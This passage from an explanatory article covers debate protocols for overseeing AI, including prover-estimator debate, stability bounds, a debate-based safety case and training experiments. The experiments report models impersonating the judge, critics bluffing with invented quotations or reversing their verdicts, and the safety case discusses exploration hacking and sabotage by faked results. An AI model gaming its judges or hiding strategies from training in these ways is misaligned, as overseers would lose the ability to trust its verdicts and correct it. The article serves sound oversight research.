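|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Bob's figure is certain to be off by half a point, but Alice cannot profit from that without knowing the direction.

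Splitting the claim further doesn't help Alice. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and Bob gives each a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly lead the judge to a true leaf, which would have won her the debate under the older rules. Under these rules, it earns her 1/1,024 of a point for saying that Bob's figure was too low. If the leaf is false, she loses 1,023/1,024 of a point, so her average is still zero.

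The example assumes that Alice knows no more than Bob. If she had made the number by multiplying two primes, she would know which half contained the factor and could collect half a point every time. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol asked about such cases. Irving answered that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He thought Alice should be unable to hide a flaw from a similar model that could read her thoughts or context, but he did not expect this to hold if she were much stronger.

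### The price of stability

Bob's freedom to spread doubt also lets him attack a true claim. Suppose Alice supports a true claim with nine true subclaims, and Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He must then give the subclaims probabilities consistent with that 0%.

A nine-step proof fails if even one step is false, so Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives every step an 89% chance of being true, which is only 11 percentage points too low. But if the claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, Bob has to say that at least five don't. The best he can do is give each study a 44% chance of supporting the drug, which is 56 points too low and much easier for Alice to exploit.

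*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures this difference with a number, ρ, which also determines how many samples an opponent needs to find a flaw. An argument is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The proof has a ρ of 9, and the nine studies have a ρ of 9/5.

Developers set ρ in advance, and each round's rewards are ρ times those of the round before. The table shows what Alice earns if ρ is 1.8 and the judge rules after a single split.

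| | Nine-step proof | Majority of nine studies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's figure for each subclaim when he lies | 89% | 44% |
| Alice's reward if Bob lies | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Alice's reward if Bob is honest | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Bob loses a quarter of a point by lying about the studies, but lying about the proof saves him a fifth of a point, so an honest Alice cannot rely on the proof. Setting ρ to 9 would protect it, because an honest Bob would then concede only 0.01 and would lose more by lying. But Alice's opening payoff shrinks with every level. With five levels, it is 1/4,096 of a point when ρ is 4 and less than two millionths when ρ is 9, which would be very hard to detect in training.

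When a claim rests on much independent evidence, Alice can make her argument stable by letting a majority of the evidence decide each point. In software, she might supply enough tests that the case for her code does not depend on any one of them. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If nine studies used the same faulty data, they could all be wrong, and a majority vote would make a false claim look secure. Stability normally affects only how many true claims Alice can establish, but if a developer relies on voting to achieve it, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

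Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, since most need every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate only for subclaims that rest on less exact evidence.

### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice's argument is stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can get at least the opening reward on average, whatever Bob does. If she usually answers falsely, some version of Bob can keep her average reward close to zero, even when her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. A developer could therefore use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked.

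The guarantee covers the average over a set of questions, so Alice may still gain by lying on a particular one. By the paper's second theorem, if nearly all the questions have stable arguments that Alice can answer, she will be right with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium, where ε is an error level the developer chooses. For an ε of 1%, Alice would be right on more than 95% of questions, but nobody would know which answers were wrong.

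The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever training changes her. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but it does not provide a way to train him. It constructs Bob by starting with uninformative probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which could take exponential computing power to find, so a developer cannot follow the same procedure.

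Whether Bob is "fairly small" also depends on how many subclaims Alice uses at a time. With *q* subclaims, the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false answers. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine. Voting over more evidence makes an argument more stable, but it also greatly increases the bound on Bob's size.

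### Sampling in place of estimating

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol for the same class of problems that doesn't use probabilities for subclaims. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply the main claim under a rule everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. Bob calculates the argument's ρ. If it exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those the result depends on most, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, the judge checks Alice's answer.

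Suppose Alice claims that all nine studies support the drug, but most do not. She has lied about at least five, so if Bob picks a study at random, he has at least a 5 in 9 chance of picking a lie. If each study's result rests on a similar vote over nine pieces of evidence, his chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 5/9 × 5/9, or 31%. In general, if his chance of picking a lie at each level is at least 1/ρ, his chance over *d* levels is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance of catching the lie.

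This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so neither debater has to know how the other will play. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and Bob's sampling works against any Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than if Bob had to keep adapting.

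Unstable arguments still lose under the new rules. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose if she offered the nine-step proof, even though every step is correct. Li and colleagues defend this restriction for arguments built on fuzzy human judgements, because an argument that needs every one of those judgements to be right deserves suspicion.

The protocol is called instance-optimal because the black-box lower bound applies to each individual question, not just to the hardest ones in a class. If the best way of splitting a question has a ρ of 4 at each of five levels, the bound is 922 judgements for an answer that is right 95% of the time. The new protocol uses one judgement per run and needs about 3,100 runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim. A better protocol could therefore use at most about 70% fewer judgements on that question.

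Bob's knowledge of the subject does not affect this guarantee. He needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The original case for debate relied on an opponent who could lead the judge straight to the error. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's abilities to do better than sampling.

### Rejecting false claims and establishing true ones

Barnes praised the technical work when prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025. But in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the work should not greatly change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem for recursive methods. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the 2026 revision kept it.

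Jacob Pfau of AISI asked why she thought so. His question concerned the difference between soundness, which means that false claims do not win, and completeness, which means that true claims can win. He suggested that if hidden flaws threaten only completeness, the result should be significant news to most people who had worried about such flaws. He also wondered whether she thought the theorem's version of Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice.

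Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because judges can stay safe by rejecting every doubtful argument. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 work.

RSA-2048 illustrates both positions. Under the new rules, Alice gains nothing by claiming that the number is prime. But if she truthfully says it is composite, she may have to defend the primality test with a proof that needs every step to be right, and the stability requirement rules out such proofs. Barnes pointed out that the debaters' mathematical concepts let them check each lemma of this proof quickly, which is not true of the search for factors. She hoped for a protocol that could distinguish the two cases, and Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

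Pfau's distinction matters greatly for safety because a developer would much rather get no answer than a false one. Whether the protocol is useful depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which cannot be determined from the theorem.

Soundness also depends on the judge. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who always believe claims with a positive tone. Alice could split a false claim into false subclaims that sound positive. If Bob gives their true probabilities, he loses when the judge accepts one. If he predicts the judge's verdicts instead, his probabilities imply that the main claim is true, contradicting his earlier estimate, and Alice can also exploit that contradiction. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. He said it could produce wrong answers even if people judged every branch of the argument, but he hoped that better protocols could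 withstand some kinds of bias.

### Training language models on the game

Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that one answer was correct. The prover split the claim into parts, the estimator gave each part a probability, and the prover chose which part to continue with. At the leaves, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

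Both debaters started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned after every round from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, with rewards for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

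Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement. Running the larger one for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

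A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows some of what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. The judge's verdicts were also noisy, so the rewards were only weakly related to whether the claims were correct.

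Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements fit a simpler explanation: the prover barely changed, so it cannot have learned much about exploiting the estimator.

Guan and Hou do not regard their results as refuting the theory, but they call the failure structural and say that small scale was not its only cause. Their experiment cannot establish this. They list small models, shallow debates and no tests with deliberately hidden flaws among its limitations. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts directly, whereas the theorem describes a game in which Bob loses exactly what Alice gains. The theorem concerns debaters who have learned to play well, which the debaters in this experiment had not done.

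The results are therefore evidence against this implementation and against assuming that ordinary training will find the equilibrium. Proposer-and-critic training on mathematics has at least changed how larger models argue, so debate training can have an effect. Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims before training it against a prover that is also learning.

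### What a safety case would have to assume

AISI researchers wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025 with prover-estimator debate in mind. It sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on such a protocol. In its scenario, a company uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent for research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The company wants to show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

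The argument has four parts: training has brought the agent close to the debate game's equilibrium, an agent at that equilibrium is mostly honest, continued training keeps it honest during use, and a few remaining errors cannot cause serious harm.

For the first part, the sketch assumes a proof that a good estimator needs only polynomially more computing power than the prover. It also assumes that practical training can find the equilibrium. The evidence it gives for this, which it describes as weak, comes from games small enough to list every strategy in a table. The developer would also need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The researchers had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

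For the second part, the sketch compares debate with a procedure, too large to carry out, that expands every argument and has people judge every branch. It assumes that this procedure would usually reach the truth, which requires judges without large systematic errors. It also assumes that small changes in the probabilities would not alter the result, because debate only approximates the full procedure. This is the stability condition again, and the researchers left the space for its evidence blank. They considered instability more a limit on usefulness than a danger, because they expected the protocol to return no answer on unstable questions.

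They also noted that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination's protection against shifting definitions, so Alice could again use "the iceberg" in two senses. Even judging every subclaim separately could miss the change. The researchers hoped a later protocol would combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

The October 2026 protocol would strengthen the sketch's case that honesty is the best strategy, because its guarantee covers each question and does not require Bob to adapt to Alice. But it still requires the stability condition and relies on the judge's verdict at the leaf. It also has no step where Bob can ask Alice what her words mean.

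## Extra rounds of rebuttal, with and without training

Most experiments with language models do not use recursion. A critic gets one turn to attack an answer, the proposer may get a turn to reply, and sometimes the critic speaks again. The dispute can narrow, for instance when the critic attacks one line of a program and the proposer defends it. But no rule limits the next round to that line, and the judge still rules on the whole answer, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about recursion. If an extra round helps, it may be because it narrows the dispute or because it gives the judge more information. If it does not help, it may be because the debaters never narrowed the dispute.

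### Early tests of a second round

The first tests used people. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with access to the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because the writers never answered the other side.

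They tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), which added written counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, picked for doing well in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They chose the right answer 72.8% of the time after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations scored 74.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

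Two studies from 2024 found the same with models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate nine kinds of question before judges of equal or lower ability. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge. Its advantage over a judge alone was small or absent on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Changing the number of turns made little difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. The researchers trained a separate model for the one-turn format so that it could learn to put its best evidence into its only speech.

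### When one critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues (2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and grid puzzles. They found that debate helped only in the three of five pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. After the critic declared whether it agreed with a solution, both sides made further speeches. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who approved every one of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

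The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but only three pairings succeeded. For a critic to be useful, the judge also had to test its objections. In the three successful pairings, transcript reviewers found that judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts in debate. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised the critic's argument. The researchers acknowledge that, with five pairings, this is a well-supported hypothesis and not yet a law.

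In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). The table gives the judge's macro-F1 scores from that update. The last two columns differ only in whether the judge saw the rebuttals.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
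| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
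| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in the other four, and the average change was less than half a percentage point. In the original study's pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the rebuttals agreed with judges who didn't on 94% to 99% of solutions.

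The mathematics rows also show how a comparison with consultancy can make debate look more useful than it is. Letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. With gpt-oss, the judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy (0.746 against 0.682), but it did just as well when it read only the solution. The critique clearly improved on the solution alone in only four rows, those with Gemini, Opus and the larger Qwen debater.

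Even there, the judge may have been copying the critic. The judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the larger Qwen critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was likely approving the critic's opinion. This works while the critic is honest. The critics in these experiments were free to agree and were not trained to win, so a commenter objected that the format was an elaborate way of grading and did not test adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to formats that make the judge's verdicts more evenly divided. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, in which debate still led by about 11 points on the puzzles and 8 on programming with the larger Qwen models.

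### Judges who start from a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues asked whether debate can change the mind of a judge who already believes something false. About half of their human judges held a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The judges then chose between two specific statements, for example about American policy towards supersonic flight in the 1970s, before and after reading a debate. Overall, they were more accurate afterwards.

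For model judges, the researchers wrote the true or false belief into the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the judge both to keep to its assigned perspective and to change its mind for sufficiently strong reasons, so these figures may partly measure how well a model plays a role. Role-playing an assigned belief cannot explain why the small model Gemma-3-4B, which had no implanted belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

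Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. This fits the pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, where the judge needed a critic who knew more than it did and whose claims it could check.

Every debate in the study had three turns per side, so the experiment cannot show what a fourth would add. In an added stage, people who had read the debate discussed it with each other. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Combining people's separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with about 61% for the same people individually. Accuracy for panels of identical models fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach agreement, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right.

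### Selecting arguments by how well they persuade

Debaters who have never trained to win may not show what a rule does under pressure. Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it in 2026 with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and the experimenters keep the one that the judge scores highest. With a critic, the best solution is the one that survives the most damaging critique:

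max over solutions *a* of [ min over critiques *c* of J(*a*, *c*) ],

where J is the probability the judge gives to the solution being right. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 unopposed and 0.2 after its worst critique, while another scores 0.7 and then 0.6. A judge working alone would pick the first, and debate would pick the second.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them with a single word, "yes" or "no". The main experiment used 28 problems from three sets: LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (proofs that a computer can check).

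On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but made them less accurate. With a critic added, selection improved accuracy instead, and a rebuttal improved it further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1. On both benchmarks, debate did better than giving the proposer extra thinking as long as the longest debate, so the gains did not come simply from more text.

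On miniF2F-Lean, the rebuttal made solutions less accurate while raising the proposer's win rate. Extra thinking worked better than debate. One possible reason is that a reader can rarely tell whether a proof will pass the checker, so the judge had to decide whether to believe a confident defence. The instructions also forbade the proposer from conceding, no matter how bad its proof was.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was not clearly better than using an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly when the experimenters averaged the judge's scores across them. Choosing the most damaging critique made little difference, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal.

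One LiveCodeBench problem shows how much the choice of critique can affect the judge's confidence. The task was to find how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which matched the one sample answer. Two critiques tested the formula on two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique calculated the true answer as 6, concluded that the formula matched by accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The stronger one calculated the true answer as 4, presented this as a counterexample, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

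The correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the end of the first arm and then needs four more, on average, to reach the end of the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails on this case, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge did not penalize the error. Selection favors the critique that convinces the judge, which in this case happened to have the right conclusion. If the proposer had been allowed a rebuttal, it could have pointed to the bad arithmetic and persuaded the judge to accept a wrong solution.

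The experiment has other limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without reasoning, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had little reason to trust them. Best-of-N selection also works on each problem separately, whereas training can teach a model one trick that fools the judge across problems.

### Debate under reinforcement learning

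Such tricks did develop in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. The proposer's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With no critic, the proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

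With a critic, these tricks did not become common. The proposer solved 74.7% of mathematics problems at its peak, compared with 72.6% for the baseline without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the researchers note that they overstated its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. The baseline's accuracy later fell, and a developer without an answer key would not know to stop training before that happened.

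The critic learned to point out skipped or unjustified steps, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned it no reward.

A rebuttal by the proposer made no difference with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a critic helped, and a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more. Solution accuracy with the weaker judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

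The speeches were much less encouraging. With the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer accused the critic of dishonesty, using bold type and capital letters. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal. This is the best evidence so far that an added round can protect a weak judge during training, but nothing suggests that the round worked by narrowing the dispute.

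Kenton et al. and Arcadia Alignment disagree about whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer. In preliminary training runs, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, whereas in the best-of-N experiments an ordinary critic was enough. Both results can be true, because a long training run gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia's researchers thought stronger critics might start to matter once the proposer had learned to exploit the ordinary one.

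### A critic that agrees and then reverses

A smaller training experiment from the same year produced worse results for the judge. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the Qwen model as judge. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

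With the weak judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than using no critic, but less accurate ones than rewarding correct answers directly. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, calling even correct ones incomplete or unfit to count as proofs. In the long version, it even told the judge in its first turn that the solution looked correct and in its last turn that it was wrong. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. The stronger judge also began rejecting more of them, but the increase was slower.

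Solution accuracy (the share of problems the proposer solves) rose while judge accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) fell. This can happen because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, so it can improve as long as right ones get higher rewards on average.

Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 95% of all solutions, right or wrong, gives 86 correct verdicts, but the proposer gains nothing by being right. A judge made too cautious by the critic might accept only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. That judge gives only about 37 correct verdicts, but a right solution is six times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded. If the critic began winning every time, right and wrong solutions would earn the same reward and the proposer would stop learning.

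Kenton and colleagues saw a similar split when they instructed both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted these claims and became less reliable. But the proposer learned to ignore its instructions and solved about as many problems as before. A developer might accept this if they plan to keep only the proposer's solutions, but not if they also want to use the judge's verdicts to decide which solutions to trust.

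### Why the two training studies differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its questions before training, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). When most solutions are right, a critic that must attack them has few real errors to find. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their proposer and critic both had more to learn at the start.

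The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B was much weaker than the model it supervised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began at about the same level as the proposer on these problems and could reason at length before each verdict. When Kenton and colleagues removed that reasoning, their critic also started bluffing and the judge was easily swayed.

The word limits set by Kenton and colleagues probably mattered as much as either. Without them, the critic had come to win almost every time. They now expect judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, while critiques in the Qwen experiment could run to several hundred.

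Speaking order explains less, because the critic spoke last both in the two versions of the Qwen experiment and in the main debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, where the judge still performed well. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's strength, the word limit and the final rebuttal separately, but only with their own models and problems, so we cannot tell from their results how much each condition contributes to the difference between the two studies. The published curves from the Qwen experiment also come from a single run of each method.

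### Rules for a critic that cheats

A commitment rule, which bars a critic from calling a solution wrong after calling it correct, would stop the critic from reversing. But a critic rewarded only for rejections would presumably attack from its first turn instead. Elasky and colleagues used such a rule, fixing the critic's position before any speeches, but they did not train the critic or test the format without the rule.

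The paper on the Qwen experiment suggests having both sides write their final statements at the same time to remove the advantage of the last word. Elasky et al. and Carro et al. had their debaters speak simultaneously, but neither team trained the debaters or compared simultaneous speaking with taking turns. Letting the proposer speak last has been tested in training, where it helped the weakened judge. However, the results on miniF2F-Lean suggest that it could also give a dishonest proposer the last word.

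The same researchers also proposed a large penalty for any critique that the proposer can show to be spurious. They have published no test of it, and its success would depend on how well the judge can tell spurious critiques from genuine ones. Suppose a false critique of a correct solution succeeds 40% of the time and earns one point when it does. If the judge recognises half of false critiques as spurious, any penalty above 0.8 points makes them lose points on average. If the judge recognises only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed four points. If the judge also mistakes a fifth of genuine critiques for spurious ones, a penalty that large would take at least 0.8 points on average from each genuine critique. A critic whose genuine critiques succeed 70% of the time would gain only 0.7 points on average from each, and would do better to stay silent.

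Kenton and colleagues tried other ways of making the critic honest. Instructing it to put the truth first had no lasting effect. In preliminary runs, allowing draws did no better than having no critic. They also used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. This critic learned only slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions itself. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what would influence them.

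Invented quotations should be easier to stop. In the debates about hidden stories, software marked which quotations were genuine. Software could check a critic's quotations against the proposer's solution in the same way, but neither training study tested this.
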